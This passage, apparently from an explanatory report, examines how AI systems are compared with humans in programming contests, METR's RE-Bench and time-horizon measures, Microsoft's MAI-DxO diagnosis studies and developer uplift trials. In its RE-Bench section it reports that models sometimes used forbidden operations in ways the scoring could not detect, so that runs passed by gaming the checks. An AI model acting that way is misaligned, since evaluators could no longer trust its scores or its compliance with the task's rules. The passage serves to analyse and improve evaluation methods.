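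For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. It submitted ten per round, for a total of 50 submissions from 1,800 programs. It used up to 760 NVIDIA processors at once.

The engineers accepted worse programs to get more of them. They compressed the model, which lowered its average score for a single program on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it run 3.7 times as fast. This made sense because the system chose from 1,800 programs, though it would have hurt a contestant who could write only one.

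One live run could have been lucky, so Ficek and colleagues ran their standard method five more times after the contest, with 200 programs in every round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The average was above Xu's score, though the worst run was slightly below it.

### Whether following the rules makes the contest fair

Contests have advantages as comparisons. The organisers choose the problems and the scoring, which meets Tao's demand for a test method that the competitors did not design. The problems are new, so a model that competes live can't have seen the answers. It is also legitimate for a system to choose 50 programs from thousands if it relies only on its own tests and the feedback that contestants get, because people discard drafts too and no rule limits how many.

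But the rules indirectly limit how many drafts people can write by limiting their time. Five hours restricts how much a student can think, while an AI system can do more work in that time if the company can afford more computers. At its peak allocation, NVIDIA could have used as much as 7,600 hours of processor time over the two sessions. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, rather than one with equal resources.

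The IOI also rules out the teamwork on Tao's list, because students must compete alone. Whether 200 runs of one model break the same principle depends on what counts as a contestant. The runs share the same trained knowledge, so they resemble a single person trying different ideas. But they work at the same time, and each can make a complete attempt at the problem. Limiting the number of runs would not solve this, because o3 could still write and compare several programs within one run. A limit on total computing or its cost would be harder to get around.

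The contests therefore support the claim that an AI system can win under the published rules. They are weaker evidence that the model is a better programmer than the people it beat. Limiting the model to one program per problem is a stricter test of that, but it puts the model at a disadvantage, since people get 50 submissions and feedback. On the 2025 IOI problems, the best of the models that Ficek and colleagues tested this way, GLM-5.2, averaged 66%, or about 396 points. That is 42 points below the gold threshold, and GLM-5.2 came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems.

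## Research engineering: equal hours and repeated attempts

Even with a cap on submissions, a contest entrant with enough computers can write thousands of programs in five hours. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that the nonprofit METR released in November 2024, counts the total hours that people and AI spend across all attempts. The best AI agents (models whose scaffolds let them work through many steps on their own) scored four times as high as human experts with a total of two hours per task, but half as high with 32 hours. Newer models have overtaken these results, but the comparison still shows how much a ranking can depend on the time allowed. METR's later measure, the time horizon, rates AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people, so the people used to set those lengths affect every AI result.

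### Seven tasks and 71 expert attempts

RE-Bench has seven environments, each with a goal and a numerical score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe them as follows:

| Environment | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what it does | Running time |
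| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program that computes running totals on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled | Prediction error on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to find the best settings for a much larger one | Error of the larger model, plus the error in forecasting it |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error on web text |
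| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *RE-Bench* and collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. On their scale, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. About 82% of the attempts made some progress, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

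METR told the experts to get the highest score they could in eight hours and offered bonuses. The experts could also use the AI tools of 2024, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised their scores. Their lead over AI at long time budgets therefore does not show that people working without AI would also have done better.

### One budget, several attempts

Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents and human experts over the same total number of hours, which could be split into several attempts. Eight hours, for example, could be one eight-hour attempt, four two-hour attempts or 16 half-hour attempts. They kept the best score for both groups, so the human score for 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different experts. The AI agents scored four times as high as the experts at two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher at eight hours and twice as high at 32.

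Taking the best of several attempts explains part of this pattern. Suppose an agent makes half-hour attempts whose scores follow a normal distribution. Its expected best score is 1.03 standard deviations above its average with two hours (four attempts), 1.77 with eight hours (16 attempts) and 2.34 with 32 hours (64 attempts). Going from eight hours to 32 therefore adds only 0.57 standard deviations for the agent. For the human experts, the same increase means going from one eight-hour attempt to four, which adds 1.03. Some of the experts' better return on extra time may therefore come from having made fewer attempts. Different experts are also more likely than copies of one model to try different ideas.

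Within the first eight hours, people also gain by building on what they have already learned. They start slowly, too. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a particular tool.

The two-hour comparison probably understates how well the people would have done with a two-hour deadline. Their two-hour scores all come from partway through eight-hour attempts, and someone with six hours left has good reason to spend the first two reading the code and setting up experiments. The factor of four also depends on the scale, since a ratio can be large when the lower score is close to zero.

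Wijk and colleagues tried several agent designs and attempt lengths and reported the best agents, a flexibility the people did not have. Choosing the best agents on the same seven tasks gives them some advantage from luck, as choosing the best of 15 equally good models would.

### When a contestant can tell which attempt is best

Keeping the best attempt is fair on most RE-Bench tasks because contestants can measure their own progress without an answer key. An engineer who has written three versions of a program can time all three and submit the fastest, and an agent can do the same.

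In the scaling-law task, by contrast, the final model uses 50 times as much computing as the largest experiment the rules allow, so contestants can't find out how well their settings perform before submitting them. Taking the highest of several final scores here is therefore oracle selection, for both people and AI.

An agent that can see its score may also try to exploit the scoring. In the Restricted Architecture MLM task, Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the software couldn't detect, though this didn't meaningfully change the study's results. The risk grows with the number of attempts, because a successful cheat can produce the highest score, which is the one kept. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs in its later work.

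Many research tasks have no score to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent could make a hundred attempts at such a task, but someone would have to read them all to find a good one.

### Hours, money, tokens and attempts

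An agent can run more experiments in an hour than a person can. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and at much lower cost. The total time budget also differs from elapsed time, since 64 half-hour attempts can all finish within half an hour on enough computers. That would matter to a company with a deadline tomorrow, though it could also put four engineers on the problem at once.

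Giving both sides equal budgets instead of equal hours would have helped the AI. Kwa and colleagues priced an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, or about $1,150 for an eight-hour attempt. Across all of METR's tasks, more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of the human equivalent. At a tenth of the cost, the money for one expert's eight hours would pay for 80 hours of AI attempts. The agents were only narrowly behind with eight hours, so they would probably have been ahead with 80. The advantage would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because several environments need expensive graphics processors, which cost the same per hour for humans and AI.

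Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are useful for comparing models but have no human equivalent. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they studied did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving well before reaching the token limit.

The human experts would have compared better with the AI agents if the comparison had matched the number of attempts instead of the hours. Kwa and colleagues also compared single AI runs with the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that score in 11% of its runs and o1-preview in 2%. The 2024 agents therefore needed many attempts to come close to the experts at eight hours.

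Newer models can reach the experts' average without repeated attempts. OpenAI's o3 did so in 40% of single runs in 2025. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's run logs, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, in 97%. This is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 beats a typical expert's eight hours on these tasks, since it involves no selection among attempts. It doesn't show how the model would compare with the best of four experts, or with people using the AI tools of 2026.

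### How METR turns human time into difficulty

METR's time horizon puts people in a different role. The contractors' working times measure how hard each task is, and METR rates models on that scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. If a task takes people t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, METR's formula for its chance of success is

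chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which roughly fits Opus 4.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

METR runs each model on each task several times, six in its most recent description, and uses the average success rate rather than the best attempt. For people, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and a model succeeds if it reaches the experts' average score.

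The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Their skill makes the recorded times shorter than an average engineer's would be, which lowers the AI's horizon. Their unfamiliarity with the code lengthens the times and raises the horizon. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

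If that ratio held for every task, using maintainers as the baseline would shrink a 12-hour horizon to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The true effect is probably smaller, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background. Even so, METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who does similar work every day, and recommends comparing the AI with a new hire or freelancer. In a separate trial of AI assistance, METR did recruit developers who knew their code.

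### Human attempts that failed

METR counts an AI's failures against it but leaves human failures out of its time estimates. In the original study, about 460 human attempts at the main group of tasks produced 286 usable successes. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would record two hours, the geometric mean of the two successes. Counting the third attempt as eight hours would raise the mean to 3.2 hours, and that person might have needed longer to finish. Dropping failures therefore makes tasks look shorter, which lowers the AI's horizon.

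ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. This would hardly change how fast the horizons grow, because an error that affects every task's estimated time by the same factor changes every model's horizon by that factor too. The growth rate could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

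Kwa and colleagues left failures out because contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up on a hard task and moving to the next one. METR paid bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others. When the researchers calculated a time horizon for the contractors by the same method as for AI, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. An AI with a two-hour horizon would beat that figure, but the comparison would partly measure how willing the contractors were to persist.

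*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's contractors. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, takes the contractors' recorded success rates at face value. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes. That range is wide enough to allow almost any claim of parity on long tasks.

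### The 2026 revisions

Data on human completion times are weakest for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

In March, METR (2026) examined the uncertainty in both kinds of figure. About 80% of individual human times fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably in that group because their recorded times are too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same month, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models'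 horizons by up to 20%.

A few tasks can have just as large an effect. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out tasks whose content was public, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the 95% range for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours.

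The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that, on many of the shortest tasks, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

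METR updated the measure again in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. Newsroom America reports that the human times for the new tasks that made this measurement possible are estimates. Timing people instead would cost about $5,700 per 40-hour attempt at the engineer's rate that Kwa and colleagues used, and often more than half of the attempts at long tasks fail.

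### Reading performance against budget

A single RE-Bench score at eight hours would have shown a near tie in 2024. Plotting performance against time budget showed that the agents led at shorter budgets and the experts at longer ones. It also showed how much each side improved with more time. A manager could sensibly use the same data to choose agents for a two-hour job and experts for a week-long project.

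The curve can also help explain why a side improves. If Wijk and colleagues' agents gained mainly from fresh starts, an agent's score in one long attempt should level off early, while the best score from several short attempts should keep rising slowly. Plotting the two separately would distinguish an agent that can develop an idea for eight hours from one that needs 16 attempts to find a good one. The time horizon doesn't show this difference, because it summarizes each model's results by how long the tasks it completes take humans and leaves out the resources the model used.

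## Diagnosis: an AI panel against doctors working alone

Giving doctors and AI equal time would not make a medical comparison equal. A doctor with a puzzling patient looks things up, asks colleagues and refers the patient to a specialist. In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard cases, while experienced doctors without any of that help got 20%. In a new version of the study, published in Science in October 2026, doctors who could use reference materials got 36% of the hard cases right, and the AI got 83%. Pooling and selecting answers explain little of the AI's lead, unlike in forecasting. The result depends much more on what the doctors had to do without, and on whether a lone generalist is the right comparison.

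### How the simulated cases work

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) into interactive exercises. The cases date from 2017 to 2025 and come from the journal's detailed accounts of difficult cases, which it publishes for teaching. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

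A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals findings only on request. It does not interpret results, and it refuses vague requests. A doctor who wants a blood count has to order that specific test, because "blood work" is too general.

Doctors and AI systems often asked for something the published case did not mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the request was off track, so Nori and colleagues had it make up realistic results that fit the rest of the case. In one transcript, the AI ordered a biopsy to check for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in tissues, and the gatekeeper invented a biopsy report that matched the disease. A gatekeeper that has the diagnosis could reveal it this way to a doctor as easily as to an AI. Physicians reviewed 508 of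 its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

OpenAI's o3 model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. In the main results, o3 also made the AI's diagnoses, so it was grading its own answers. Physicians checked o3's grades for 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with only five of the 112. They thought four of those five were too strict. Even if all five mistakes had lowered the doctors' score, correcting them would have raised it by only about nine percentage points.

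### What the panel and the ensemble added

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a scaffold in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. In the ensemble setting, several panels work through the same case separately, and another panel picks the final diagnosis.

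The paper gives these results, with o3 as the model in every version of the panel:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The ensemble beat the doctors by 65.6 points, and o3 alone, with a short generic prompt, beat them by 58.7. So o3 had about nine-tenths of the lead before Microsoft added the panel or the ensemble. The panel's gain of 3.3 points over o3 alone was not statistically significant, but it cut costs substantially. Weaker models gained more from the panel, which added 11 points on average across all the models that Nori and colleagues tried.

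The panel helped in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered toxins available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The ensemble is a form of best-of-n without oracle selection, so a hospital could use it too. It costs $2,449 more per case than a single panel because the patient would need every test that any of the panels ordered. It gets 3.6 more cases right in every hundred, so each extra correct diagnosis costs about $68,000 in tests. The ensemble gives a more impressive result to report than a single panel does, but few hospitals would choose to run it on every patient.

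Extra testing does not explain the AI's lead either, because the panel with a budget spent less than the doctors and still made the correct diagnosis four times as often.

### The 21 doctors and what they went without

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each diagnosed about 36 cases, making 764 diagnoses in total. The cases were the 56 most recent in the set, which the developers had not looked at while building MAI-DxO. The AI figures in the table cover all 304 cases, but this did not favour the AI, which did slightly better on the newest 56. The panel got 47 of those (83.9%) right.

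Most of the 56 cases were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those. The doctors could have looked the cases up online, so Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. This was a sensible way to stop them from finding the answers, but it also took away the references that doctors use at work. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had removed textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and feedback, all of which are central to modern medicine.

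The AI had no search engine either, but working closed-book put the doctors at a greater disadvantage. A language model has absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training, while a doctor learns which conditions to suspect and looks up the rest. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here, because a doctor who would have recognised a rare disease after five minutes with a reference book counts as having failed.

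The doctors' specialties did not fit the cases. The diagnoses ranged from Covid-19 pneumonia to tumour-induced low blood sugar in a newborn. A family doctor would refer most such patients to someone else, but the exercise did not allow referrals. A doctor who correctly suspected cancer and would have sent the patient to an oncologist scored nothing without naming the exact disease.

Some smaller differences also favoured the AI. The researchers set no time limit, but they asked the doctors to finish as many cases as they could, which rewarded speed. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The doctors did not find out whether their answers were right, so they could not learn from their mistakes, while Microsoft's developers had 248 older cases on which to refine the panel. That refinement can't explain much of the AI's lead, though, since o3 did nearly as well without the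 panel.

The AI could also ask several questions at once, while the doctors could ask only one at a time in their chat window. When Nori and colleagues restricted the panel to one request per turn, its accuracy on the 56 cases did not change. Few of the comparisons in other fields tested the effect of a small inequality so directly.

Carvalho and colleagues also called 21 generalists too small a sample for broad conclusions. Chance doesn't explain the doctors' low scores, because even the best of the 21 got only 41% right, less than GPT-4o. But generalists alone can't represent the medical profession, however many are tested. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that the AI's success rate was more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians". The physicians' rate is an average of doctors working alone, though a reader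 could easily take the phrase to mean doctors who had worked together.

### The 2026 study let doctors look things up

The study in Science kept the 304 NEJM cases and added a set closer to ordinary emergency medicine. Those cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymised emergency department records. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results on 22 October. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, also gives a score for doctors without references, which makes it possible to compare the conditions:

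| Cases and human condition | Doctors | MAI-DxO | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, no references (2025 study) | 20% | 85.5% | 66 points |
| NEJM, no references (2026 study) | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| NEJM, textbooks and internet search (2026 study) | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| Emergency cases (2026 study) | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

The 16-point difference between 20% without references and 36% with them would measure the effect of references only if the doctors and cases were the same, or if the researchers had assigned them to the two conditions at random. Individual doctors in the 2025 study differed a great deal, and the best of them scored 41% without references, more than the 2026 average with them. If the doctors with references were stronger or got easier cases, they would have scored higher than the other group even without references.

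The 2026 study's own 22% is a better starting point because both groups were tested on the same version of the benchmark. From there, the difference is 14 points, though the same caution about who got which cases applies. A clean test would have each doctor solve some cases with references and some without, assigned at random.

A doctor with internet access who searches for an unusual set of symptoms may also find the published case, or an AI-generated summary that names the disease. Nori and colleagues banned internet access in 2025 for this reason. Answers found this way would make references look more useful than they are with a new patient, and the AI's lead look smaller.

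Whatever their exact value, the references reduced the AI's reported advantage but did not reverse it. In 2025 the AI was right four times as often as the doctors. After the Science study, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. On emergency cases it was 1.7 times as accurate.

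The doctors did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases with references, while the AI did 3 points worse. This is probably because the NEJM cases require knowledge from many specialties, which a language model has and generalists lack. If the NEJM cases were simply harder, the AI should have done worse on them too. The two sets also differ in how complete the records are, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to treat the 33-point lead as the better guide to how the AI compares with generalists on the patients they usually see.

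As in 2025, most of the AI's accuracy came from the underlying model. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger base models and the panel added to it. Microsoft tried the panel with models from five companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. If the 83% is the score of the best of many models, luck could account for three or four points of the 47-point lead.

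The panel still made a difference in some cases. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve problems and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

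### What remained unequal

The 2026 doctors were still generalists. IT之家 notes that specialists or teams from several specialties, whom the experiment did not include, normally handle cases like those in the NEJM set. A textbook can help a family doctor recognise a rare blood disorder, but it is a poor substitute for a haematologist who has seen ten patients with it.

A rule against language models now also takes away a tool that many doctors have at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of the doctors who responded said they used AI professionally. Far fewer did when the association first asked in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, and most use is for paperwork and summaries rather than diagnosis. Allowing language models would make the comparison one between AI alone and doctors with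 AI, which is closer to the 2024 randomised trial in which Goh and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4.

Typing questions to a gatekeeper is also an unfamiliar way for doctors to work, whereas a language model works with text all the time. Doctors can't see that a patient is pale or short of breath, or notice that an answer sounds uncertain. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* had ten physicians, from new graduates to specialists with 15 years' experience, work on hospital cases under the same conditions as an AI agent called MIRA. That removes any complaint about unequal tools, but it does not help doctors whose skill lies partly in examining people.

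The cases leave out much of a doctor's job. None of the patients in the NEJM set is healthy or has a minor complaint, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that was not there. A system that is quick to suspect rare diseases will do well on a set full of them and might do harm in a clinic where most patients have common illnesses. The emergency cases are more typical, but they are still simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. According to 박, Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will involve real patients.

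### A single model on real emergency cases

In April 2026, Science published another study, which compares a single model, OpenAI's o1, with doctors, without a panel or ensemble. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first released it in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They tested o1 on several kinds of medical reasoning. The early version included NEJM cases and easier cases from the journal's teaching platform. The model read a fixed description of each patient, listed possible diagnoses and proposed the next test.

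The published study added patients from a real emergency department. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, reports that o1 also did better than physicians on the other tasks. It concludes that such models may be useful for second opinions, especially early on, when information is limited, but should only assist doctors until trials with new patients confirm the results.

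This 12-point lead can't come from pooling, a panel or choosing among runs. It is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33-point lead on emergency cases, but the two are hard to compare because GPT-5 is a newer and stronger model than o1, the patients were different, and MAI-DxO had to request information while o1 was given its information.

Receiving the information is an advantage, because deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. A hospital record contains the symptoms a nurse chose to write down and the results of tests a doctor chose to order, so it already reflects human judgment about what might be wrong. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The model, using the medical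 records, correctly proposed that a history of lupus had led to inflammation of the heart, but it relied on somebody having recorded the lupus. The physicians in the comparison would have had the same advantage if they read the same records, so this affects what the test measures more than whether the model or the physicians do better.

Microsoft designed its gatekeeper to remove this help. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases have the advantage of being real, while Microsoft's exercise tests the whole process of reaching a diagnosis. AI did better than individual doctors in both studies.

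### One doctor or a clinical team

Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". They say that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of NEJM cases, and that medicine divides the work among specialties for this reason.

A hospital can be much more accurate than its doctors working alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cases fall evenly into ten specialties, and each doctor solves 70% of the cases in their own specialty and 15% of the others. A doctor given a random case would be right 20.5% of the time, almost exactly the result in the 2025 study. A hospital with one such doctor from each specialty would solve 70% if it always sent patients to the right one. Real hospitals sometimes refer patients wrongly, but doctors who score 20% individually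 could still make up a hospital that does nearly as well as the AI.

The better reason to compare AI with a team of doctors is that a single model already has the breadth of knowledge that a hospital gets by employing specialists. MAI-DxO's use of a panel is a weak reason, because the five "doctors" are the same model with different instructions and share its knowledge and most of its mistakes. o3 alone scored almost as high, so removing the panel would make the comparison look fairer while changing almost nothing.

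The 2025 data would have allowed a modest test of teamwork. On average, between 13 and 14 doctors diagnosed each of the 56 cases, but the paper reports only their individual results. If three doctors each had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of them would be right 49% of the time. The true figure would be lower on hard cases, because doctors probably miss many of the same diagnoses. Someone would also still have to recognise the right answer. Nori and colleagues could have given the doctors' diagnoses to the same final panel that chooses among the AI's diagnoses. This would have shown how much of the ensemble's method also works for people, although generalists who pool their answers still lack a specialist's knowledge.

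The argument for comparing the AI with individual doctors is that many patients see only one. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places, where the realistic alternative to the AI is a generalist with a textbook and perhaps a phone. A team of specialists is expensive, while running o3 costs about 15 cents per case. For a health service that can't offer its patients a team, the relevant figure is the AI's lead over one doctor.

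But this argument supports the NEJM result less than it seems to. A rural family doctor sees very few patients like those in the journal, and should refer most of them quickly. With no spending limit, the panel ordered thousands of dollars' worth of tests per case, and a small clinic may be unable to do a scan or a biopsy at any price. A study meant for such clinics would use ordinary patients, limit both sides to the tests the clinic has, and give credit for a good referral. The emergency cases come closer to this than the NEJM cases do, though an emergency department has scanners and specialists on call.

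Microsoft's results are good evidence that the AI diagnoses hard cases better than a generalist working alone, with or without references. They don't support the broader claim that it diagnoses them better than doctors do in practice, because a patient this ill would be in a hospital with a team. To test that claim, researchers could give a few specialists and a generalist the same opening sentences and gatekeeper, let them consult one another, and count their agreed diagnosis as a single answer. If the cases were new and unpublished, the doctors could use the internet as well.

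## Uplift trials: people with AI against people without it

Doctors are more likely to use a diagnostic system at work than to compete against one, as they did with MAI-DxO. In an uplift trial, people do the work in both arms, so researchers don't have to decide how many runs of a model equal one person's attempt. But they still choose how much training the AI group gets, which models it can use, how long people work and for what pay, and which tools the control group keeps. Participants can also drop out or refuse to take part. Trials with models from the same few months of 2025 have variously found a large gain, no clear gain, or a loss.

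### What random assignment leaves unequal

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in traits such as skill and experience, but it doesn't equalize what the researchers give them afterwards. If the AI group gets a chatbot and a day's training in using it, the trial measures their combined effect. Random assignment also includes only people who agreed to take part, and it doesn't prevent more people from dropping out of one group than the other.

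A drug trial can hide who got the drug by giving everyone else a placebo. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, point out that no placebo exists for a language model. People who know they don't have AI may give up sooner, or may work harder to prove themselves. People who have it may use it more than they normally would because they think the researchers expect it. Researchers can still keep the graders from knowing which group an answer came from.

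Some people in the control group may use AI anyway, which is called contamination, and some in the AI group may ignore it. If using AI has the same effect on everyone, then

measured effect = (u − c) × effect of using AI

where u is the share of the AI group that uses it and c is the share of the control group that does. If AI raises scores by 20 points, but only 90% of the AI group uses it and 30% of the control group does too, the trial will find a gain of 12 points. Contamination is getting harder to prevent because search engines now show AI-written answers.

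### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR's first trial of AI assistance. The programmers worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on their project. Each programmer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Every programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers could not produce the result.

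The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they took 19% longer (95% range 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The 19% slowdown is corrected for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the uncorrected difference was 34%. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown.

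Becker and colleagues tried to limit most of the inequalities that random assignment leaves. They paid developers $150 an hour, supplied the AI code editor Cursor, and gave live training followed by occasional feedback. Screen recordings showed that developers used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden and never prompted it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. If the same shares held across all tasks, the formula gives a slowdown of about 24% from actually using AI, though this ignores automatic code completion, which developers used on most tasks. Dropout was low and nearly equal, with seven tasks unfinished in the arm without AI and six in the arm with it.

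The developers' familiarity with their projects probably explains part of the result. People who know the code have less to gain from help because they work much faster, as METR's maintainers did compared with its contractors. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The result may not apply to new projects or to people who have just joined an existing one.

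Whether the developers had enough practice with the tools is still in dispute. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found little sign of learning within the first 50 hours. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI hardly changed the estimate. Becker and colleagues did find a speed-up of about 25% beyond 50 hours, but it came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks would reduce the 25% speed-up to about zero.

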